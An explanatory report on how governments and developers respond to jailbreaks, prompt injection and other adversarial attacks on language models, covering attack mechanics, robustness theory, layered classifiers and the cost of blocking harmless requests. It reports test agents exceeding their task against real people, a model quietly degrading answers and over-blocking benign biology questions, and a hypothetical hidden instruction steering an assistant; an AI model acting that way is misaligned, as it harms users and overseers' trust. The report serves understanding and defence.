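# Governance responses to adversarial attacks on large language models

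## What these attacks are and who is expected to respond

An adversarial attack on a large language model is an input chosen to make the model behave in a way its developer tried to prevent. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. Most attacks consist of ordinary text. An attacker can type the text into a chat window or put it on a web page that the model will later read, without breaking into the developer's computers.

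Developers have made these attacks harder but have not found a way to stop them all. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by over 100 experts, concluded that developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from helping with well-known and plainly harmful requests. Governments therefore have to decide what developers owe the public when they cannot fully repair a flaw in their product, and who may check that they meet those obligations. Their responses so far include testing programmes, reporting laws and powers to have a model withdrawn.

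### How a model produces text and learns to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A refusal is also a sequence of tokens, which training has made probable after certain kinds of request. The model does not look up a rule about which subjects are forbidden.

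That training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the next token better. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model will continue almost any kind of text, including kinds the developer does not want it to produce.

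Models learn to refuse requests in the second stage, post-training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences published by the US standards agency NIST, describes a typical sequence. The developer first trains the base model on a small set of high-quality example answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model that predicts which answer a person would prefer. The language model then answers many prompts and is rewarded for answers that the second model scores highly. If people preferred a polite refusal to bomb-making instructions, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. Many developers also use adversarial training, which means collecting successful attacks and training the model to resist them. Because this defence requires examples of attacks, it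 tends to lag behind new ones.

Post-training limits harmful output but does not necessarily remove the model's underlying ability to produce it. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can target post-training interventions to restore that ability.

For this reason developers do not rely on the model alone. The system that customers reach through a website includes more than the model, and a request may pass through several safeguards, which are measures that prevent or detect misuse. A safety classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller model, may read the request and block it. If the request gets through, the system combines it with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions written by the application's builder. A classifier may then read the answer and cut it off. The company can also keep logs, close the accounts of people who seem to be probing for weaknesses,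 limit the number of queries, or reserve some functions for customers who have proved their identity.

Engineers call this layering defence in depth. Its value depends on the layers failing at different times, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that classifiers can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. Stricter classifiers also block more harmless requests (false positives).

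### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red-teaming

A jailbreak is an attack in which the user words a request so that the safeguards fail. For example, a publisher's chatbot might answer questions about its books and have access to the ending of a new detective novel, with instructions to keep that ending secret. The chatbot refuses when a reader asks who the murderer is, but gives the name when the reader presents the same question as part of another, innocent-looking task.

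Jailbreaks differ in how many kinds of request they work on. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws out forbidden answers to many different requests, even in unrelated subjects. A narrow jailbreak works on one request or a few. For example, a trick that gets a publisher's chatbot to give away a novel is narrow if it works for nothing else, but universal if it opens up everything the publisher told the chatbot to withhold. An early universal jailbreak, which users could attach to almost any question, circulated soon after ChatGPT's launch. Vassilev and colleagues use the term transferability for a separate property, whether an attack found on one company's model also works on another's, so a universal jailbreak may work on only one product and a narrow one can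 work on many.

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. Suppose someone asks an assistant to compare three campsites. One campsite's owner has added a line to its web page, in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads the page to rank that site first. The assistant does so, and the user never learns why. Such attacks are possible because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads in one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues call this form indirect prompt injection. They use "direct" for cases where the user types instructions that override those of the application's builder, which overlaps a good deal with jailbreaking.

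The campsite owner needed control over a document the model would read, while the novel reader only needed to be able to send questions. An injection can do more harm when the model is an agent, because an agent can act on what it reads. For example, an agent that manages a mailbox might forward private messages to a stranger.

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it, to find failures before others do. For example, the publisher might hire ten people to spend an afternoon trying to coax the ending out of its chatbot. They may use the same methods as a malicious user, but they have permission and report what they find to someone who can fix it.

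### Who is attacking whom

Public debate tends to file every alarming AI story under one heading, although the stories involve different culprits and victims.

When a user jailbreaks a model, the attacker is the developer's own customer, so checking identities and closing accounts are sensible countermeasures. Any harm usually falls on people outside the conversation, such as the target of a cyberattack that the model's answer makes easier.

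In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user through the model. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the user often suffers, through leaked data or false advice. Closing that user's account would punish the victim. Better remedies include filtering instructions out of what the model reads and limiting what an agent may do after it has read untrusted content. A hidden instruction can itself contain a jailbreak, so an investigator looking at a log of bad output may need some time to work out which of the two happened.

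A model can also misbehave without an attacker. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in one of the UK AI Security Institute's own cybersecurity tests and mentions no outside attacker. The institute had given AI agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs they went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring. Vassilev and colleagues leave failures of this kind out of their catalogue, and Bengio and colleagues also separate malfunctions from malicious use.

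Malfunctions therefore fall outside the subject of adversarial attacks, except in incident reporting. Anyone drafting a reporting law has to decide whether it covers malfunctions, because the people affected may be unable to tell at first whether someone provoked the model. British ministers now face that choice. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says they will consider how operators should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and it lists both malicious use and loss of human control among their concerns.

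### The parties

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the models and usually run them on servers they control. They can retrain a model, change its classifiers or switch it off. Many more companies build products on these models by adding a system prompt, further training or a connection to their own data. A weakness in one model can therefore affect many products, and each product may add weaknesses that the developer never saw. For example, a bank's chatbot can leak bank records that the developer never held.

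Outside researchers find many of the flaws. Some work at universities or security firms, and some take part in bug bounties, in which a company pays for reports of working attacks. The actual attackers range from curious customers to criminals and state-linked groups.

In the United States, the main federal testing body is a centre within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. Documents since October 2026 use the name CAISSI. According to the centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it serves as industry's main contact in the government, makes voluntary agreements with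 developers and leads unclassified tests, which focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

The same centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which is an unusual role for a safety tester. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning what people can do with a model's help that they could not do with tools they already had. The centre works by agreement, but its parent department has stronger powers. In June 2026 the department used an export control order that led Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5.

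The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the British science ministry. It tests models and their safeguards, often before release and sometimes jointly with its American counterpart. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute's work and stressed that it "is not a regulator". The institute depends on developers' cooperation, so there is no guarantee that it will get access to a model before release, or that any action will follow if it disagrees with a company about safety. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no general power over AI releases to enforce this.

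The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is in a stronger position. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law-firm briefing, the office can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which are talks with the provider's engineers and lawyers.

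US states also legislate. California's SB 53 sets rules for reporting incidents and requires developers to be transparent about their safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they manage severe risks.

### Where policy can act

These parties can step in at four points in the life of a model:

- Before release, a law can oblige the developer to attack its own model, or to show an authority the results. Such tests capture one moment. Vassilev and colleagues caution that they may understate what someone with more time, money or luck could achieve.
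- When someone discovers a flaw, rules or customs can settle who hears of it first. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder privately tells those who can fix the problem before making it public. A jailbreak found by a researcher may have harmed nobody yet, so a law about incidents may not reach it.
- After an incident, a law can require a report to an authority. Each law sets its own threshold for what counts as a serious incident.
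- Withdrawal takes the model away from its users. CNAS puts cutting off public access at the far end of a scale that starts with a patch and passes through broader repairs to the safeguards and access for verified users only. It works while the developer runs the model on its own servers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

Britain has the least legal coverage of the jurisdictions described here. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in British law, including no requirement for safety evidence before release, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

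## From altered images to altered prompts: why the attacks work and how they differ

Researchers had studied attacks on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, for nearly a decade before ChatGPT appeared. Much of the vocabulary that lawmakers now apply to chatbots, including "robustness" and "adversarial example", comes from that work. A classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers recording each pixel's brightness and returns a label such as "panda". In this setting, an adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gives a wrong label.

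### Altered images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these pictures "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and picture they tried, they could produce a copy that a person could hardly tell from the original but that the network got wrong. One network labelled a series of these copies "ostrich".

Random noise had much less effect. When the team added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, a network still classified about half correctly. It classified none of the adversarial digits correctly, though the changes to them were far smaller. Some adversarial changes also worked on networks that the team had not used to make them, including networks trained on entirely different pictures. The success rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

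Three years later, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that one faint pattern, added to almost any photograph, could make a classifier mislabel it. The same pattern also worked on different networks. Such a pattern is the closest historical parallel to a universal jailbreak.

The attacker's problem has a standard mathematical form, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, set out roughly as follows:

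maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label and δ is the change the attacker makes. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the limit on that size. The attacker looks for the change within this limit that raises the loss the most.

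*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple reason why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a classifier's output. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel that has a positive weight and darken every pixel that has a negative one, so that each change pushes the score in the same direction. With n pixels, weights of average size m and a change of ε per pixel, the score moves by ε × m × n.

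Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and the average weight has size 0.01. The attacker changes each pixel by 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The score moves by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2.0, so a starting score of −1 becomes +1. Under the usual formula for turning a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), the classifier's probability for the wrong label rises from about 27% to about 73%.

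Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight had size 0.01, such changes would typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth as much as the coordinated attack. The attack's effect also depends on the number of pixels. With only 100 pixels, the coordinated attack would move the score by 0.02.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under attack, with a larger limit of 0.25 on the change to each pixel. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers make them behave almost linearly so they are easier to train.

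That second step is less certain. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks respond along the line between a normal picture and its adversarial copy, and found more bends in that direction than in a random one. The arithmetic fully explains the linear case but is at best part of the explanation for deep networks. Theorists have kept working on the question, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

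Defences have improved, but they make classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures. The most common defence is adversarial training, which here means training a classifier on altered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 classifiers trained this way with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, the best ordinary model classified 99.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the most robust model 93.6%. Under a standard attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, the robust model's accuracy fell to 75.28%. RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which Bunzel took the models, lists its accuracy as 73.10% under the strongest attack known against it.

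Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the problem as "long-studied, yet still unsolved". People do much better than models on some of these tests. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six participants stayed above 93% accuracy on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns, while most of the models did badly. But *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that some adversarial pictures also appear to fool people who have little time to look.

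### Why refusal training leaves gaps

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the most widely cited explanation of jailbreaks, traces them to two features of how developers train language models.

They call the first "competing objectives". A developer trains a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can word a request so that refusing it would go against habits that the rest of the training strongly reinforced. The model may then comply. The publisher's chatbot described earlier has a similar conflict, since it has to be helpful about a novel without revealing the ending.

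The second feature is "mismatched generalisation". Pre-training covers a very wide range of languages, formats and styles, and the model learns to work in all of them. Safety training uses a much smaller and more uniform set of examples. A request may therefore take a form that the model understands but that resembles none of the safety examples. The model can still carry out such a request, but it may not refuse when it should.

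Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design attacks, then tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The test requests included 32 that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own red-teaming, so the models' safety training had targeted exactly this kind of request. The attacks succeeded on all 32, and on over 96% of all the requests tested. In one control, the team reversed the instructions in one of the attacks, and GPT-4 stopped giving forbidden answers altogether, which suggests that the attack had worked because of the conflict between goals. Both models are long out of date, so the success rates are a poor guide to current products, but the explanation has held up better.

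More recent evidence is consistent with this. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a Qwen model to refuse more helpfully in five areas of risk, such as mental health crises. The model's compliance on one benchmark of harmful requests fell almost to zero, even when testers varied the language in 19 ways, and it refused fewer harmless requests. However, it was considerably less safe on adversarial prompts outside the five areas than it had been before this training.

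The two causes remain a hypothesis, which *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls prominent. The paper adds that researchers still do not have a good understanding of why particular attacks succeed.

If Wei and colleagues are right, making models larger will not solve the problem. A larger model is still trained toward several goals that can conflict, and it may gain abilities faster than its developer can extend the safety training to cover them. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. A small safety classifier, for example, may fail to interpret a disguised request that the large model behind it can interpret.

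### How an altered prompt differs from an altered image

An image attack causes a mistake, such as a classifier misidentifying an animal. Wei and colleagues point out that a jailbreak instead draws out something the model is able to do. Legal texts about inputs that cause a model to make a mistake, like the EU AI Act's wording on adversarial examples, therefore describe image attacks better than jailbreaks.

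Most of the other differences make language models harder to test. In *Position*, researchers at Anthropic and ETH Zurich argue that the field has moved from a clear problem it could not solve to a vaguer one that is harder to solve and measure (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

An attacker can make a pixel 2% brighter but cannot make a word 2% different, because text does not vary continuously. With an image, a computer can use calculus to work out which way to adjust every pixel and quickly find a nearly worst-case change. According to Rando and colleagues, the same methods work poorly on text, often little better than random search, and human experts have found many of the best attacks. But CNAS reported in June 2026 that a new generation of automated methods had made jailbreaks easier to find.

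For a regulator, this makes a clean test result hard to interpret, since the testers may have missed an attack. Even image researchers often overestimated their defences. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

The limit ε also has no obvious equivalent for text. Image researchers needed a limit because the correct answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, a model that answers "dog" is correct. In a jailbreak, the developer wants the model to withhold instructions for a weapon whatever the user types, so the attacker can write one line or fifty pages.

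Gilmer and colleagues had already questioned the limit for images. They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have:

- Some must make a change that nobody can detect.
- Some may make obvious changes but must preserve the content, like a pirate who crops a film to get it past a copyright filter.
- Some may submit anything that does not look suspicious to a person.
- Some may build an input from scratch as long as it carries a certain payload, like the advertisement in a spam email.
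- Some may submit anything at all.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker had to make changes too small to notice, although most research on defences assumed this constraint. For instance, a vandal who wants to confuse a self-driving car can knock over a stop sign, which is easier and more reliable than painting an invisible pattern on it. Jailbreakers are among the least constrained attackers, since they can write whatever they like as long as it gets the model to answer the forbidden request.

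Success is also harder to recognise. A computer can count a classifier's errors because each label is right or wrong, but a language model produces free text, and people disagree about what counts as harmful. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. Attackers can fool the judge as well as the model. A developer whose output filter resembles the judge may get an excellent score because both miss the same harmful answers.

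Human judges cannot reliably judge whether an attack succeeded either, because a non-expert cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Some technically successful attacks are also trivial. For example, a user who pastes in a dangerous text and persuades the model to repeat it has learned nothing new.

Finally, the people involved have different interests. In the classic image attack, the attacker assumes that someone might look at the picture and notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues contrast this with an illegal stream of a boxing match, whose viewers tolerate odd cropping because they want to see the fight. Similarly, a jailbreaker both requests and reads the model's answer, so they have no reason to make the prompt look normal except to get past the company's filters and monitoring.

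Prompt injection shares features with both image attacks and jailbreaks. As in the classic image attack, the user is deceived, and the attacker has good reason to hide the text. Success is also easier to judge than with a jailbreak, since an agent either forwarded the private email or did not. But like a jailbreak, the hidden instruction can be worded in any way.

An image classifier has to label every image correctly, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues think it is too optimistic to conclude that chatbots are easier to defend, because dangerous knowledge can take many forms and a user can split a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless.

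### Where "small input change" fits, and where it misleads

People often describe adversarial attacks as small changes to the input that cause large changes in the output, which is accurate for some attacks on language models. Many of these models now accept pictures as well as text, so the older problem of altered images applies to them too. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes how Hadi Amini and Md Jueal Mia of Florida International University used tiny pixel changes to bypass the safeguards of smaller models that accept pictures. A person looking at the altered picture might see only a panda.

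Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also make a model's results noticeably better or worse, even when nobody is attacking. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) presents a light form of extra training meant to reduce this weakness. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses attacks in which someone swaps words for synonyms until the model gives a wrong answer.

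The phrase misleads when people apply it to jailbreaks in general. A jailbreak can be much longer than the request it contains and look nothing like it. Someone who searched only for slight variations on known prompts would miss most of what attackers can do.

It also suggests the wrong remedy. An image classifier should ignore changes too small to see, but a language model needs to respond to some small changes in a text. Replacing "largest" with "smallest", or metres with feet, alters very little on the page but changes the right answer. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six leading models on programming tasks and found that fewer than half adapted when an edit of this kind reversed the meaning of the task, which suggests that the others were not sensitive enough to small changes.

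### What a rule can ask for

Some defences for image models come with a mathematical guarantee, called certified robustness, that no change to an image smaller than a set limit will alter the model's output. The guarantee covers every attack within that limit, including those nobody has invented yet. A regulator could write such a guarantee into a standard, choose the limit and have a laboratory check it.

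No comparable guarantee exists for jailbreaks in general. The regulator can't write one because there is no measure of distance between prompts that separates attacks from legitimate requests, and no precise test of whether an answer is harmful.

Researchers have produced narrower certificates. *CluCERT* presents one that covers synonym swaps, and Zhou and colleagues describe one that covers random changes to a prompt. A defence called SmoothLLM comes closest to addressing jailbreaks. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and follows the model's majority response. The original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once enough of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that the attack then usually fails. That is plausible for attacks made of odd strings of characters, but an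 attack written in ordinary sentences can survive a few altered characters.

A law that only requires a model to be "robust" therefore leaves the important choices to whoever applies it. They must decide which attackers the model must withstand, how long those attackers may try, which requests count, who judges the answers and how many harmless requests the developer may block. A limit on blocking harmless requests is essential because a model that refuses everything would pass any test of refusals.

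A usable requirement has to fill in those details. For example, ten experienced testers with ordinary accounts might work for 200 hours to break the system. It would pass if they found no single technique that produced usable answers to more than two of fifty specified requests, and if it blocked fewer than one in 200 harmless ones. Even then, the result would apply only to the version tested. Rando and colleagues complain that companies change their systems without announcing it, so outsiders cannot tell whether an earlier finding still holds.

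### Is full robustness out of reach?

In *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, Park (2026) relayed a WIRED report that officials had nevertheless told Anthropic to make a model impossible to jailbreak before releasing it, which security experts considered technically impossible.

CNAS summarises the experts' reasoning. A model learns from examples where to draw the line between answering and refusing. More and better examples bring the learned line closer to the right one, but no model generalises perfectly from them. Some requests will therefore fall on the wrong side, and an attacker can look for them.

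Experience with images supports this. Gilmer and colleagues observe that in many settings, if a model makes any errors at all, a sufficiently powerful attacker can find inputs that cause them. In one artificial task, an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that made fewer than one mistake in 100 million on randomly chosen inputs. An attacker can search for mistakes that are too rare to have much effect on ordinary users.

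The argument falls short of a proof, though, because it does not show that every possible model must generalise imperfectly, as existing ones do. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that a large enough network can in principle represent a function that resists adversarial changes. But nobody knows how to train a network to learn such a function.

Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to close the gap with theorems. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. If the bad part has a share α of the mixture, there is a prompt that brings it to the fore, and the length needed is at most

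(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

where β measures how easily text can tell the two parts apart and ε is a margin of error, unrelated to the limit on pixel changes. Because α appears inside a logarithm, training it down helps only slowly. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds just 6.9/β to the length. The theorem depends on the model really being such a mixture, and it concerns the model alone. A company can also limit the length of prompts or check the answers.

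*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses standard assumptions from cryptography to construct language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. This rules out an efficient filter that works for every model, but it does not show that the models people use are like the constructed ones.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a theorem about defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it, and checked the proof by computer. If such a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, it cannot make every prompt safe. To see why, consider a series of safe prompts that approaches the limit of what is acceptable. The defence leaves each of them unchanged, so it must also leave unchanged the prompt at the end of the series, which lies exactly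 on the limit and is no longer safe. Under further assumptions, a whole region beyond the limit also stays unsafe.

Bhatt and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover safety training, filters on the model's answers, human review, or classifiers that reject a prompt instead of rewriting it. Those are most of the safeguards companies use. The proof is a good reason not to rely on rewriting prompts alone, but it does not show that a combination of safeguards must fail.

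Even where a theorem does apply, it usually proves only that a successful attack exists. For example, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that a model with one adversarial prompt has infinitely many, because an attacker can always add some harmless text to the one that works. This result doesn't make the first prompt any easier to find.

The time, skill and money an attack takes matter more to the public, as does whether the company notices the attack before it succeeds. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, argues similarly in a section under his own name that, for security, the number of errors usually matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other models. Companies already use malware detectors on this basis. They assume that a determined attacker can get past the detector, but still find it useful against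 everyone for whom the effort isn't worthwhile.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing group FAR.AI, found large differences between providers in how well their safeguards resist widely available jailbreaks. These differences would be hard to explain by the imperfection of learned boundaries alone. CNAS also accepts that developers can harden their defences enough to make successful attacks difficult, although no model is secure in principle.

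Making attacks harder may still not be enough. Rando and colleagues distinguish a model's average performance under attack from its performance against the best attack available, and see much more progress on average performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes progress on worst-case robustness as slow. Average performance is probably good enough for a publisher who wants to keep a novel's ending secret, but if a developer's model gives the wrong person instructions for a biological weapon even once, the result could be a disaster.

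## How strong current safeguards are, and what they cost users

Each layer of safeguards described earlier hinders some people who mean no harm. Figures on how well a product resists jailbreaks therefore need to be read alongside the number of harmless requests it blocks.

### What happens to a request

Refusal training is the layer of protection inside the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before GPT-6 Astra's release, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyberattack jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still did not refuse 8.5% of the requests, which is too many to rely on refusal training in a model that OpenAI rates as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

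Classifiers around the model are meant to catch what it fails to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt its own. An older version used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, so it could miss harmful answers that look innocent without the request. The new classifier reads the two together and checks the answer repeatedly as the model writes it, so it can cut the answer off partway.

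This took about 50% more computing than the older version, so the team added a first check that needs much less. As a language model writes, it produces a large set of internal numbers called activations. A "linear probe" turns these into a score, as the linear image classifier described earlier does with pixels. The team estimates that, for one mid-sized model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

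The probe checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. On recorded jailbreak attempts, a probe and a classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone. Their scores were also less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and defence in depth depends on low correlation.

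Developers can handle blocked requests without refusing them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and told the user it had done so.

The layers described so far mostly assess one conversation at a time, while account monitoring looks for patterns across many. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher-risk and uses more context when monitoring them.

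To support this monitoring, Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and to models of similar or greater capability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from other companies' platforms. It uses the records to find attacks spread over many requests and harmless requests that it blocked by mistake. The company promises not to train models on this data, to log all employee access to it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Businesses that cannot let anyone else hold their data for a month are unable to use these models.

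The last layer is access for verified users. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards removed, and Anthropic at first offered it only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations could apply for access through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI has a similar scheme called Daybreak. These programmes help with requests whose wording does not show whether the person asking is a defender or an attacker. They also make the accounts of approved organisations more attractive to steal.

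### Setting the threshold

A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks a request. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 1,000 blocked requests is harmful.

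Now suppose the company lowers the threshold until the classifier catches 99.9% of harmful requests but blocks 5% of harmless ones. Each day, the classifier stops roughly one more harmful request and blocks 400,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the extra request could do.

Real systems can do better than the 1% in this example. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month, from 1 December 2025, in a "shadow deployment", where it scored requests without blocking any. It would have refused 0.05% of them, which is equivalent to 5,000 of the 10 million in the example. Anthropic's first published version had refused 0.38%.

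An average like this doesn't show which users are affected most. That classifier covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so most users would never have noticed it, but a chemist might have run into it every week. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

### The safety margin

With Fable 5, Anthropic went much further and blocked many requests that it knew were probably harmless. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the requests that are blocked but probably harmless a "safety margin". The margin reduces the chance that the classifier misses a harmful request. It also means that an attacker who gets only slightly past the boundary reaches material that was unlikely to be dangerous anyway.

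For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. Ransomware is an example. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual use covers work that security professionals do every day but that looks the same as an attack, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
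- Low-risk dual use leans towards defence. It includes finding software flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic means to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction, and most of the safety margin lies here.
- Benign uses include debugging and installing security updates. Anthropic does not intend to block them, but some get caught in the margin.

At launch, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered any of its classifiers. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects, including attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing product.

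The safeguards affected biologists most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was delaying the release by weeks or months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gave "What is protein?" as an example of a question that triggered them.

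In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's training rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. A classifier that distinguishes harmless from harmful requests more accurately can block fewer harmless ones without missing more harmful ones, which changing the threshold alone can't do. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches dangerous biology requests, but it gives no rate.

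Some overlap between legitimate and harmful requests will remain however good the classifier becomes. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A request for help with that work could come from a drug company or a poisoner. After the update, Fable 5 therefore still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic conceded that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for research.

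Safeguards also interfere with the work of programmers and security staff. The classifier that Anthropic added after the US government's order of June 2026 flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Users can at least work around a block they know about. Fable 5 originally gave worse answers, without notice, to people who wanted help training advanced language models. Understanding AI reports that after protests, Anthropic switched to openly passing those requests to the weaker model.

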